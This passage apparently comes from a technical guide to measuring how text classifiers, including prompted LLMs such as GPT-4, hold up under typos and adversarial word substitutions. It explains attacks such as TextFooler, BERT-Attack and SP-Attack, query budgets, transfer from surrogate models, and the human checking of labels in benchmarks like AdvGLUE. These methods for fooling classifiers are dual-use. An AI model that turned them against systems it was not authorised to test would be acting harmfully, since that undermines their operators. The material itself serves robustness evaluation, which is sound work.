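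accuracy after a search ≥ worst-case accuracy.

The gap can be large, and better searches reveal more of it. TextFooler reduced a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on 1,000 long film reviews to 13.6 percent, and BERT-Attack reduced it to 11.4 percent. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports a further average reduction of 15 percent in accuracy after the attack compared with TextFooler. Li and colleagues also found that BERT-Attack succeeded more often when it considered more candidate words at each position.

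Greedy search has only a limited theoretical guarantee. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes a proof that a greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value of the attack's objective, the quantity the search tries to increase. The proof covers two older families of neural network, and its bound applies to the objective, not to the number of items that end up with a wrong label.

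The inequality holds only if every counted change preserves the correct label. If a search turns a negative review into a mixed one and counts the classifier's new label as an error, the measured accuracy can fall below the true worst case. A very low score after an attack may therefore reflect bad test items as well as a weak classifier.

### The query budget

A query is one request to the classifier, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries the search may make per item. The budget matters as much as the choice of attack when interpreting a result, because a search that finds no error shows only that it found none within that many queries.

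TextFooler ranks the candidate words in a text by deleting each one once before it tries any replacement. A 215-word review therefore needs about 215 queries for the ranking alone, and a cap of 200 would end the search before it changed anything. Jin and colleagues counted an average of 166 queries for 20-word film-review sentences, 1,134 for long reviews and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. Testing 1,000 long reviews would take over 1.1 million queries. With a prompted classifier, each query also includes the whole prompt template.

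An attack that makes more queries does not necessarily find more errors. BERT-Attack needed 454 queries per long review and still found more errors than TextFooler. An earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm used 6,493 per review and left the classifier's accuracy at 45.7 percent, though it was tested on only 50 reviews.

Published averages can also understate how many queries an attack needs. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) attacks 1,000 examples from each of four datasets and reports the success rate, but it averages the number of queries over successful attacks only. Failed searches tend to take longer because they run until nothing is left to try, so an evaluator planning a query budget should count them too.

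When a prompted classifier's answers vary between runs, a search with a large query budget can succeed by chance. Suppose a model mislabels a certain clean item on 1 percent of runs. Over 400 queries, it would give at least one wrong label with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 percent, even if none of the changes to the input had any effect. A search that stops at the first wrong label would record this as a success. Rerunning each successful input several times, along with the clean original, exposes most of these false successes.

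It also helps to report accuracy at several points within the budget, such as after 100, 500 and 2,000 queries per item. If accuracy is still falling at the last point, a larger budget would probably find more errors.

### Searching the tested model or borrowing inputs

An evaluator can search for inputs that cause errors in a surrogate model, then test them on the target classifier. This relies on transfer, meaning that the inputs also cause errors in the target. It takes far fewer queries than searching on the target directly, because each new classifier needs only one query per input. The evaluator needs probabilities only from the surrogate, which can be an open model on a local machine. Every tested classifier also receives the same texts.

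The drawback is that many inputs that fool one model do not fool another. TextFooler's searches on two older networks produced long film reviews that BERT still labelled correctly 88 to 90 percent of the time, while a search on BERT itself cut its accuracy to 13.6 percent. Testing BERT only on the borrowed inputs would have made it look almost immune. Inputs transferred better when the task was to judge how two sentences relate. Borrowed inputs cut BERT's accuracy to 59 to 68 percent, but a direct search cut it to 4 percent.

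Comparing models on identical texts can also be unfair. A classifier that resembles the surrogate probably shares more of its weaknesses, so the choice of surrogate can influence the ranking. Direct search avoids this problem because it looks for each model's own errors, but every model then needs to face the same attack, constraints and budget. If one provider returns probabilities and another returns only labels, the search has less to guide it on the label-only service, which may look more robust for that reason alone.

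A sensible compromise for a team choosing among several classifiers is to screen them all with borrowed inputs, then search directly for inputs that cause errors in the one or two it might adopt. Good results on the borrowed inputs are weak evidence that a classifier is safe.

### DecodingTrust: two rounds of borrowed inputs

*DecodingTrust* shows how much the choice of surrogate model can matter. It tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as zero-shot classifiers on sentiment, duplicate questions and several tasks about whether one text follows from or answers another. Its results may not apply to newer models.

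The first round used AdvGLUE, whose human-checked items earlier researchers had made by attacking BERT-like models with 14 methods. For the second round, the evaluators made a new set, AdvGLUE++, by running five word-changing attacks, including TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, on the open generative models Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. These attacks need a score for each label from a classifier's final layer, which a prompted model lacks, so the evaluators used the probability of each label's wording, given the prompt, instead. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the successful inputs, without running the attacks on either model.

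The table gives averages over six test sets with the simplest of three templates.

| 2023 results | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 drop | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean items | 87.61 percent | | 79.14 percent | |
| AdvGLUE | 78.18 percent | 9.43 points | 67.37 percent | 11.77 points |
| AdvGLUE++ from Alpaca | 55.64 percent | 31.97 points | 49.23 percent | 29.91 points |
| AdvGLUE++ from Vicuna | 58.99 percent | 28.61 points | 50.42 percent | 28.72 points |
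| AdvGLUE++ from StableVicuna | 63.34 percent | 24.26 points | 59.73 percent | 19.41 points |

*DecodingTrust* reports GPT-4's drop on AdvGLUE as 8.97 points, but the averages it gives differ by 9.43 points. The reported figure matches the drop for another template, so it is probably a copying error.

A bigger problem is that the AdvGLUE++ drops don't seem to compare the same items before and after they were altered, so the accuracies are safer to quote. Adding each drop to the accuracy beside it always gives the same clean accuracy for each model, 87.6 percent for GPT-4 and 79.1 percent for GPT-3.5. These are the averages for the clean items behind AdvGLUE, but AdvGLUE++ started from a different selection of items.

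On AdvGLUE alone, both models look fairly robust. The best fine-tuned model on the benchmark's public ranking lost 26.89 points, nearly three times as many as GPT-4. That comparison probably overstates GPT-4's robustness, because the inputs were found by searching for errors in BERT-like models. When the inputs were found using open models that work more like GPT-4, its accuracy fell by a further 15 to 23 points. Using different models to find the inputs may not explain the whole drop, because the items and the mix of attacks also changed.

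Despite the lower averages on AdvGLUE++, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both classified the sentiment of its film-review sentences more accurately than those in AdvGLUE. GPT-4 scored 77 to 85 percent on them, compared with 69.92 percent on AdvGLUE's. Much of the drop on other tasks came from identifying duplicate questions. GPT-4 labelled 92.18 percent of AdvGLUE's question pairs correctly but only 23.14 percent of the AdvGLUE++ pairs made with Alpaca, far worse than guessing between two labels. Changing one word can alter whether two questions mean the same thing, so the original labels may no longer have been correct for some of these pairs.

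Individual examples are more conclusive. In one, changing "experienced" to "skilled" made GPT-4 reverse its sentiment label for a sentence.

### Changing a single word

TextFooler and similar attacks can change many words, but changing one is often enough. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that 49 percent of TextFooler's successes on film reviews changed only one word, as did 66 percent of those of CLARE, another attack. Certain words worked repeatedly, such as "online", which made a classifier mistake business news for technology news when inserted.

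The researchers, most of them at MIT, turned this weakness into two measures. For a word w, κ(w) is the share of correctly classified sentences that the classifier gets wrong when w replaces one of their words, at whichever position works best. The robustness score ρ averages over the whole vocabulary V:

ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w).

A ρ of 90 percent means that the average word can flip 10 percent of the sentences. Measuring this exactly requires putting every word into every position of every sentence. For a fine-tuned BERT with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, this took 197 GPU hours on news topics, where ρ was 90.9 percent, and 115 GPU hours on film reviews, where ρ was 83.8 percent. On film reviews, 95 percent of words could each flip at least 12.4 percent of the examples, and the most powerful 0.1 percent, about 30 words, flipped as many as 49.4 percent.

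To save time, Xu and colleagues also used gradients to guess which substitutions were most likely to flip the label, tested those first and stopped after a set number of consecutive failures. Any flip the search misses counts as resistance, so this method can overestimate ρ but not underestimate it. It put ρ at 91.5 percent for news and 86.4 percent for film reviews.

ρ does not account for meaning, so if replacing "foolish" with "brilliant" changes the prediction, that counts against the classifier even though the label ought to change. The score is therefore best read as a measure of how easily single words change the prediction, not of robustness to changes that preserve the label.

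Their attack, SP-Attack, does check that meaning is preserved. It takes the 50 words with the highest κ, tries each at every position and collects up to 50 versions that flip the label. It then picks the best version based on its similarity to the original, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and how natural it is, measured with BERT's predictions. An attack counts as a success only if the similarity exceeds 0.8. Human raters judged that 93 percent of the altered film reviews and 87 percent of the altered news items kept their label, compared with 69 and 80 percent for TextFooler.

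SP-Attack succeeded on 93.5 percent of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly and 82.7 percent of the news items. Across four datasets and two fine-tuned classifiers, the lowest success rate was 73.2 percent. The success rate on film reviews can be this high even with ρ above 80 percent, because most words fail to change how a given sentence is classified, but an attacker needs only one that does.

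In the MIT news article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Chandler (2025) describes the meaning check as a large language model deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The check in the paper is only a similarity score with a threshold, backed by human ratings of a sample. Chandler also attributes almost half of all label reversals in some applications to 0.1 percent of the vocabulary. The paper's figure of 49.4 percent is the share of examples that such words can flip, not the share of reversals they cause.

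A team can't run this test directly on a prompted classifier behind a provider's service, because finding the strongest words quickly requires access to the model's gradients. It could still test a short list of suspicious words. Trying 50 words in every position of a 32-word review takes 1,600 queries, and the team can reuse the list for every item. But κ depends on the task, so words that fool a news classifier may have little effect on one that sorts complaints.

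### Searches run on prompted classifiers

Recent work searches for these inputs directly on prompted models. The main obstacle is that many services return a label without a probability, so the search has no measure of how close a failed change came to flipping the label. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) asks the model to state its confidence in words and uses the answer as a rough guide. In one example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a film-review sentence kept its positive label through five attempted substitutions while the stated probability of the wrong label rose. Two substitutions then turned the label negative. As with the older attacks, the success rate increased when the search could change more words and choose from more synonyms.

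Asking for a confidence figure changes the template, which can change the model's answers. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore rerun the inputs that caused errors with the template the classifier will use in practice, and count only those that still cause errors.

*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) also targets zero-shot classifiers, using language models together to write the altered texts. It counts a text as adversarial only if the meaning survives and the model still misclassifies it. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to adapt an attacker to a particular target without access to the target's gradients. This makes the attack more realistic where an opponent can practise on the service. However, training adds to the query budget, and comparing two classifiers would require training the attacker equally hard on both.

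### Whether reasoning first helps

A prompted model may be more robust if it writes out its reasoning before giving a label, because restating the content of a review might make it depend less on any single word. The published evidence for this is indirect. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which prompting for step-by-step reasoning significantly improved robustness, but concludes that such models remain vulnerable to some degree.

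*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models that write out their reasoning with models that reason internally, in numerical form. Adversarial inputs harmed both kinds, but written reasoning was generally more robust, especially when the attacker had full access to the model. Because the tests used maths and visual tasks and compared only these two ways of reasoning, they do not show whether a sentiment classifier should reason at all.

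A team can test this on its own items by running the same search on two versions of the classifier, one that answers immediately and one that reasons first. Both versions should get the same number of queries per item. Reasoning makes each query slower and more expensive, so a fixed budget would cover fewer queries on the reasoning version and make it look safer than it is.

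## Building the paired test set and checking its labels

Noise generators and adversarial searches sometimes alter a text in a way that changes its correct label. The evaluator therefore needs a file of clean items and a matching file of their altered versions, with labels that people have checked.

### The procedure

1. Draw source items at random within each class.
2. Give each original and its altered version the same ID, and store them side by side.
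3. Confirm that the text has changed.
4. Have people label the altered texts without seeing the original labels.
5. Freeze both files before running any classifier under test.

Sampling the same number of messages from each class provides more examples of rare classes. Suppose a support desk sorts messages into four classes, and safety complaints make up 5 percent of its traffic. A simple random sample of 400 messages would contain only about 20 safety complaints, while drawing 100 messages from each class would provide 100. Overall accuracy must then be weighted to match real traffic. It is the sum of w × a over the classes, where w is a class's share of real traffic and a is the accuracy on that class.

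A few rows of the paired file might look like this:

| ID | Original | Altered version | Original label | New label from people | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 017 | The battery died after two days | The battry died after two days | Complaint | Complaint | Keep |
| 018 | Cancel my last order | Cancel my last order | Cancellation | None | Unchanged, so flag it |
| 019 | Support never solved my problem | Support solved my problem | Complaint | Praise | Remove the pair |

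Short texts often stay unchanged when typos are added at a fixed rate. MULTYPO rounds the number of typos to a whole number, so a four-word request gets none at a typo rate of 10 percent. If 30 percent of the texts are unchanged and accuracy falls by 10 points on the rest, the measured drop across the whole set is 7 points. Keeping unchanged texts is reasonable if the typo rate comes from real traffic, where many short messages have no typos, but readers need to know how many texts were unchanged.

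The people who relabel should see only the text, because knowing the original label might lead them to confirm it. They should also label some unaltered originals, since people disagree with the labels of those too, but no one should label both versions of the same item. Jin and colleagues shuffled original and altered sentences together when they had people check TextFooler's output, though they used only two judges and 100 source sentences per task.

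If altering a text has changed its correct label, or people can't agree on a label, the evaluator must remove the whole pair. Removing only the altered version would mean that the two accuracies were computed on different items. People may disagree because heavy noise has made a text unreadable, and removing such items makes the noisiest condition look easier than it is. The evaluator should therefore count the removed pairs separately for each noise rate.

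Freezing means saving both files with a version number and a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents that reveals any later edit. An evaluator who corrects labels after seeing the results will tend to check most closely the items a favoured classifier got wrong. If a real mistake turns up later, the evaluator corrects it in a new version and reruns every classifier. A direct adversarial search produces different texts for each classifier, so the evaluator freezes the clean file first and has people relabel the successful texts from every search under the same rules.

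### What wrong labels do to the result

Take a classifier that chooses between two labels and is right 90 percent of the time, on clean and altered texts alike. Its true accuracy drop is zero. Now suppose that the alterations changed the correct label of 10 percent of the items, but the file still lists the old labels. On those items the classifier's correct answers count as errors, and only its mistakes match the file. Measured accuracy is

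0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

or 82 percent, an apparent drop of 8 points for a classifier that lost nothing.

More generally, if a is the true accuracy and b the share of items with outdated labels, the apparent drop is b(2a − 1), so better classifiers lose more. With 10 percent of labels outdated, a classifier with a true accuracy of 95 percent scores 86 percent and one with a true accuracy of 70 percent scores 66 percent, which shrinks a real gap of 25 points to 20. When there are many possible labels, a wrong answer rarely matches the outdated label, so the apparent drop is larger. With 60 labels, the 90 percent classifier would score about 81 percent.

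Outdated labels do more damage among the recorded errors. The classifier appears to get 18 percent of the altered items wrong, but half of those errors (9 of the 18 percentage points) are correct answers to texts with outdated labels. If an evaluator collected the errors as a set of adversarial examples, half of its labels would be wrong.

The formula can also give true accuracy from measured accuracy, m. If people relabel a random sample and find that a share b of the labels are outdated, true accuracy for a two-label task is (m − b) / (1 − 2b). This assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on items whose label changed, which is doubtful because many of those texts are probably ambiguous. Removing the bad pairs is therefore safer than correcting for them.

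### How researchers built AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE is the best-documented attempt to build such a test set with human checks, and it supplied items for the ChatGPT and *DecodingTrust* tests described above. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) started with five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests.

| Task | What the model decides | AdvGLUE test items |
|---|---|---|
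| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative | 1,420 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same thing | 422 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 1,864 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 968 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 304 |
| Total | | 4,978 |

They drew their source items from GLUE's development sets, taking 1,000 items from each of the three large tasks and the whole set for the other two. They then combined 14 methods:

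- Five change words. TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack work as described earlier, SememePSO takes replacements from a database of word meanings, and CompAttack combines the other approaches.
- Five change sentences. SCPN, T3 and AdvFever alter the structure or wording, while StressTest and CheckList add distractions such as "and true is true" or a random web link.
- Four supply examples that people wrote or built from templates: other parts of CheckList and StressTest, plus the datasets ANLI and AdvSQuAD.

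The automatic attacks searched for errors in three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same type) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. An altered text made for one surrogate passed the transfer filter only if the other two also misclassified it. For attacks on words, the researchers then discarded texts in which more than 15 percent of the words had changed. For attacks on sentences, they kept the versions with the highest automatic similarity scores.

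Crowd workers first practised on 20 clean items, and only those who got at least 85 percent right went on to check the remaining altered texts. Five workers labelled each text, and it stayed in the set only if at least four of them chose its original label.

Wang, Xu and colleagues report that only about 10 percent of the generated examples kept the original label by at least four of five votes. Automatic filters removed most of the other 90 percent before anyone saw them, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that people rejected them. The table below, calculated from the paper's filter rates, follows 100 altered texts that fooled a surrogate, averaged over the five word-changing attacks.

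| Task | Removed automatically | Removed by people | Kept | Share of checked texts that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 53 percent |
| MNLI | 80.8 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 71 percent |
| RTE | 77.4 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 58 percent |
| QNLI | 82.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 70 percent |
| QQP | 84.7 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 68 percent |

People still rejected more than half of what they saw, which is reason enough to always check an attack's output before using it. Rejection rates depended heavily on the kind of change. On film reviews, workers rejected about 22 percent of TextBugger's texts, many of which contain only misspellings, and 63 percent of TextFooler's.

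Most rejections happened because too few workers agreed, not because they agreed on a different label. Some of that disagreement would have occurred on clean text too. On clean MNLI items, the qualified workers were individually right 80.4 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, only about 75 percent of clean items would have received at least four correct votes out of five. The main vote included no clean items, so the share of rejections caused by the attacks is unknown.

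An evaluator should not copy two features of the finished set. The human vote covered only the automatic attacks on words and sentence structure. The researchers left out the distraction and human-made items, 1,760 of the 4,978, because they considered them valid by construction or already checked. The filters also changed the class balance, reducing negative sentences from 49 percent of the film-review source set to 42 percent of the AdvGLUE version.

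Most importantly, the published drops weren't measured on matched pairs. ELECTRA, another fine-tuned model, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE, but the GLUE average includes many items with no altered version in AdvGLUE, and the 747 human-made items in AdvGLUE have no clean originals in GLUE. The 51.47-point drop therefore reflects both the alterations and other differences between the two sets of items.

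The way the researchers split the data is well worth copying. They divided the source items first, then published the altered versions of a tenth of them and kept the rest hidden, so variants of one sentence can't appear in both parts. The public part has 148 film-review sentences, the same number as in the ChatGPT test described at the start.

### Why items that fooled other models overstate the error rate

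AdvGLUE selected its automatically generated items because they fooled three surrogate models, so they are useful for finding weaknesses but unsuitable for estimating how often a classifier will make errors in use.

Suppose an evaluator adds typos to 1,000 reviews and keeps only the 100 that a surrogate model then mislabels. The classifier under test gets 60 of those 100 wrong, an error rate of 60 percent. It would have gotten only 20 of the 900 discarded reviews wrong, so its error rate on all 1,000 is 8 percent. The filtering alone makes the error rate look more than seven times as high.

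In AdvGLUE's results, a newly fine-tuned BERT scored 33.03 percent on the film-review items, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A model does that badly on a two-way choice only if the items were chosen to fool models like it.

Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the concern that such filtering is unfair, since a model could rank highly by making different errors from the surrogates. They argue that their items expose shared weaknesses, because ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, scored lower on average than RoBERTa. This is fair evidence that the items transfer between fine-tuned models, but models' error rate on these items is still not an estimate of their error rate on ordinary messages.

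Keeping only successful attacks also raises the share of wrong labels, because an edit that changes the correct label counts as a success when the classifier rightly changes its answer. *Double Perturbation* (2021) measured this by asking people for the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. The sentiment stayed the same for 85 percent of the original examples but only 71 percent of the vulnerable ones, which a search had selected because the swap flipped the classifier's label.

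A noise test should keep every altered item, including those that fooled no model. For an adversarial test, the success rate should be the number of valid successes divided by the number of items the search attempted. On AdvGLUE's film reviews, TextFooler fooled the surrogate models on 95.38 percent of the sentences they had labelled correctly. After filtering, the figure fell to 8.97 percent, partly because the transfer and word-change filters also removed some valid attacks.

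### How often automatic attacks change the label

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports the largest human study of these attacks, in which 378 adults judged more than 3,000 film and service reviews. Each person first labelled five original and five altered texts, shown one at a time and never as two versions of the same review. Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.78 percent of the originals and 71.86 percent of the altered texts, which came from nine word-changing attacks.

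Participants disagreed with the dataset's label on 28 percent of the attacked texts, but they also disagreed on 11 percent of the originals, so the attacks account for roughly 17 points. Agreement varied widely by attack. Participants matched the dataset's label only 55.4 percent of the time, little better than chance, for BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to suggest replacements. They matched it 85.9 percent of the time for TextFooler, which was not significantly different from the rate for the originals.

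That result seems to conflict with AdvGLUE's high rejection rate for the same attack. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, went further, estimating that 96 to 99 percent of successful attacks, depending on the method, do not preserve meaning. Much of the conflict arises because the studies asked people to judge different things.

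| Study | Test that TextFooler's text had to pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | One person gives the dataset's label | 85.9 percent |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues, film reviews | Four of five people agree, and the majority gives the original label | 37 percent of the texts people checked |
| Hauser and colleagues | Every changed word preserves the meaning | About 4 percent, estimated |

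Hauser and colleagues had people rate single word changes from 1 to 7 and counted a change as valid if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree". They estimated the chance that an attack with i changes is entirely valid as q to the power i, where q is the share of single changes that are valid. This assumes the changes are independent, which they are not. For TextFooler, about 24 percent of changes rated in context scored above 5. At that rate, an attack with two changes has a 5.8 percent chance of being entirely valid, and one with three has a 1.4 percent chance.

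It also doesn't measure whether the label is still correct, which is what matters for a classifier test. Replacing "soup" with "stew" in a complaint about a restaurant changes the meaning, but the text is still a complaint. For *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, five people relabeled each of 5,581 altered texts to check only whether the original label still applied. In one invalid example, an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", which turned a negative review into a positive one.

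Attacks succeed less often under stricter validity rules. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who altered film reviews by hand under such rules fooled the classifier about half the time, while the best automatic attack succeeded up to 93 percent of the time. But people needed only 10.9 queries on average, and some algorithms needed thousands. A person who makes careful changes may therefore be a more realistic opponent than a program that gets much of its success from broken text.

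Ordinary noise is far less likely to make a label wrong. *Brittlebench* used a language model to check samples of each simple perturbation, and three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest ones, such as typos and merged or split words. In 99.8 percent of the judged cases, the question kept all the information needed to answer it. A team that only adds light typos can therefore relabel a random sample, but a team that replaces or deletes words should relabel every item it plans to use.

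### Using a language model to check labels

Human relabelling is slow, so many evaluators use a language model to check whether the original label still fits the altered text. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge altered film reviews and news items. On the unaltered originals, GPT-4o gave the correct label for only 91.5 percent of the film reviews and 89.4 percent of the news items. A checker that mislabels about a tenth of the clean texts can't reliably detect bad labels in a set where perhaps a tenth of the labels are bad.

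The checker may also share the weaknesses of the classifier under test. If the same synonym misleads both, the checker rejects a valid item, so the test misses one of the classifier's errors and overstates its robustness. Using a checker model from another provider reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because adversarial inputs that fool one model often fool others.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out that when a model and a person disagree on a label, the human label may be wrong, or the text may allow more than one reasonable label. The study therefore recommends comparing model–human agreement with agreement among people.

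*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. Many models passed on some datasets and failed on others. On ratings of summaries, most passed for coherence and relevance but failed for the other two qualities. So a model's success on film reviews doesn't show that it can check support messages. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a later test, includes a variant that also fails a model for making the labels more consistent than people do. The evaluator needs to remove ambiguous texts, and a checker that is confident about every text would hide them.

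The checker also needs to be tested. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) gives model judges texts with deliberately reversed labels, along with harmless paraphrases and layout changes. An evaluator can do the same with, say, 100 altered messages that people have checked, 50 whose label changed and 50 whose label stayed the same. If the checker does well, it can screen the full set, while people label a random sample of both the items it accepts and the items it rejects. Sampling only the accepted items would miss valid attacks that the checker wrongly rejected.

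### Test items that the model may have seen

An accuracy drop can look too large if the model saw the clean items in training but not their altered versions. Suppose a classifier would score 80 percent on unseen clean messages and 78 percent on the same messages with typos, a drop of 2 points. If memorizing the clean messages raises its score on them to 90 percent, the measured drop becomes 12 points, 10 of which come from memorization.

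Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured this kind of gap with paraphrases instead of typos. They used results from small Llama 2 models that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on test items. For each model, they subtracted accuracy on the paraphrases from accuracy on the original questions, then subtracted the same gap for a Llama 2 model without that training.

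| What the model trained on | Extra gap between originals and paraphrases |
|---|---|
| Legitimate training items only | −1.2 points |
| The test items, for a single pass | 6.2 points |
| The test items, standard setting | 18.7 points |
| Paraphrases of the test items | −9.1 points |

Training on the originals alone thus created a gap of almost 19 points on average. Training on the paraphrases reversed the gap, so leakage of the altered texts can hide a real drop. *LogitTrace* (2025) adds that leaked items can still help a model after rewording or translation. Scores on both the original and altered texts may then be too high, and it is hard to predict whether the measured drop will be too large or too small.

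It is essential to subtract the gap measured on models that have not trained on the test items. On HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the best ending for a passage, such models still scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because rewording made the endings harder to judge. Without that correction, Xiao and Cheng would have found leakage almost everywhere.

Leakage seems to matter less in models that no one has deliberately contaminated. Across 47 public models, the extra gap had a median of zero and was 3.5 points or less in 95 percent of cases, though it reached 16.4 points for one model on school maths problems. The models' ranking hardly changed when paraphrases replaced the originals, which is reassuring for comparisons. However, the models date from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 era, and a false drop of a few points can still matter when the real drop is only two or three.

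An evaluator can seldom rule out leakage by inspection. Even with access to the training data, searching for matching text misses paraphrased copies, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes. Memorising an item may not change a model's answer, but leaked items can raise scores substantially. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on data that included six benchmarks averaged 53.27 percent on them, compared with 42.47 percent when trained on a similar amount of clean data.

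AdvGLUE is particularly exposed to this problem because its altered test items are hidden, but GLUE published the development sets they came from, labels included. A model's training data could easily include the originals but not the altered versions, which would inflate the drop.

The best protection is a set of items that no model has seen. A support team can use its own recent messages, provided it has permission and removes personal details. It should also check whether the provider may train on the text it receives, because a test set is no longer private once a service keeps it. A team without its own messages can write new ones or generate them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested generated problems on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by removing part of each item and asking the model to restore it. The models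 were less able to restore these items than those from older benchmarks, though the researchers suspect that patterns in some problems helped the models guess.

Public items are still useful for comparison with fresh ones. If typos lower accuracy by 12 points on a public set but by 3 points on fresh messages of similar length and difficulty, leakage is a likely explanation for the difference.

### Source sets that are too easy or too hard

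The choice of source items also affects how clearly a test shows a difference in robustness between two classifiers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 messages are so obvious that typos don't change how either classifier labels them. On the other 100, typos make classifier A lose 10 correct answers and classifier B lose 30. Accuracy on the full set drops by 1 and 3 percentage points, and many readers would call the two about equally robust, but on the 100 borderline messages alone it drops by 10 and 30 points.

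On a very hard test set, accuracy on clean text is already close to chance, so noise can't lower it much. This problem also affected the XNLI results. A classifier that chooses among four equally common labels and scores 30 percent on clean text would lose only about 5 points if noise reduced it to guessing, so it can look stable.

*Brittlebench* makes the same point with variances. If a model answers a share p of an item's altered versions correctly, the variance within that item is p(1 − p). This is zero for items the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and largest, at 0.25, for items it gets right half the time. The brittleness score is the average of this variance over all items, divided by the total variance in correctness. Suppose a model always gets eight of ten items right, always gets one wrong and gets one right half the time. The average variance within items is 0.025,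 all of it from the last item, and the total variance is 0.1275, so changes in wording account for about 20 percent of the variation.

An easy test set can be even less informative if its items have leaked into training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear there word for word, so much of the useful evidence comes from a small number of hard items that haven't leaked.

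A pilot run on clean text with a model outside the comparison shows whether the source set has this problem. The evaluator can sort the items into easy, medium and hard by that model's results and draw enough from each group to compare classifiers within it. The classifiers under test should not do the sorting. If the evaluator keeps only items that a classifier gets right on clean text, its clean accuracy starts at 100 percent, so run-to-run variation in its answers can only add to the measured drop. The easy items still belong in the set, weighted by their share of real traffic, because a team also needs to know how its classifier will perform on ordinary input.

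## Fixing the prompt and reading the label

After freezing the paired test set, the evaluator has to decide what text surrounds each item and how to turn the model's reply into a label. Either decision can change the measured accuracy more than the typos do.

### The same template in both runs

An input-perturbation test keeps every character of the template fixed. In *Brittlebench*, adding five quotation marks at each end of the question lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points, about twice the 8.5-point drop from typos. The same script should therefore build both the original and perturbed prompts. Saving every finished prompt lets the evaluator check that the two prompts in each pair differ only in the message.

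The evaluator also needs separate data for choosing the template. Suppose ten templates all have a true accuracy of 80 percent. On 200 items, each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the highest of the ten scores would be about 84 percent if their errors were independent. The excess is smaller in practice because the templates tend to fail on the same items. If the evaluator chooses the template with the highest score on clean text, only part of this excess carries over to the altered text, and the rest shows up as an accuracy drop. Choosing the template with the smallest drop on the test items instead makes the classifier look too robust. A few hundred other labelled items, altered in the same way, are enough for choosing.

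### Why one template is not enough

A result from one template may not hold for others. The table shows invented results for one model on 400 support messages, using five zero-shot templates that the evaluator wrote before running any of them.

| Template | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short instruction | 90.0 percent | 86.0 percent | 4.0 points |
| B: role description first | 90.0 percent | 79.0 percent | 11.0 points |
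| C: labels in reverse order | 88.0 percent | 83.0 percent | 5.0 points |
| D: a definition for each label | 91.5 percent | 85.5 percent | 6.0 points |
| E: message before the instruction | 89.5 percent | 84.0 percent | 5.5 points |
| Average | 89.8 percent | 83.5 percent | 6.3 points |

Templates A and B are equally good on clean text, so a team that tested only clean messages would have no reason to prefer either. With typos, B makes 28 more mistakes than A. An evaluator who used only A would report a 4-point drop for the model, and one who used only B would report an 11-point drop.

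The remedy is to fix a small set of templates in advance, run each on the clean and the altered items, and publish every template's results along with the average and the range. The templates should differ as competent people's templates do, for example in the order of the labels or the position of the message. Leaving out a template because its accuracy drops too much would defeat the purpose. To exclude templates that nobody would use, the evaluator can fairly set a minimum clean accuracy beforehand, using the separate data.

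A team that has already chosen template B needs the figure for B, and the other four rows are useful mainly for deciding whether to switch. Anyone making a claim about the model needs the full range across templates. A comparison of two models should use the same templates for both and include the number of templates on which each model performed better.

*Brittlebench* cites earlier work arguing that the worst result across rewordings is more informative than the average. That makes sense for a chatbot, whose users phrase their requests differently. The worst result is too pessimistic for a classifier with one tested template, since its owner would never deploy the worst wording.

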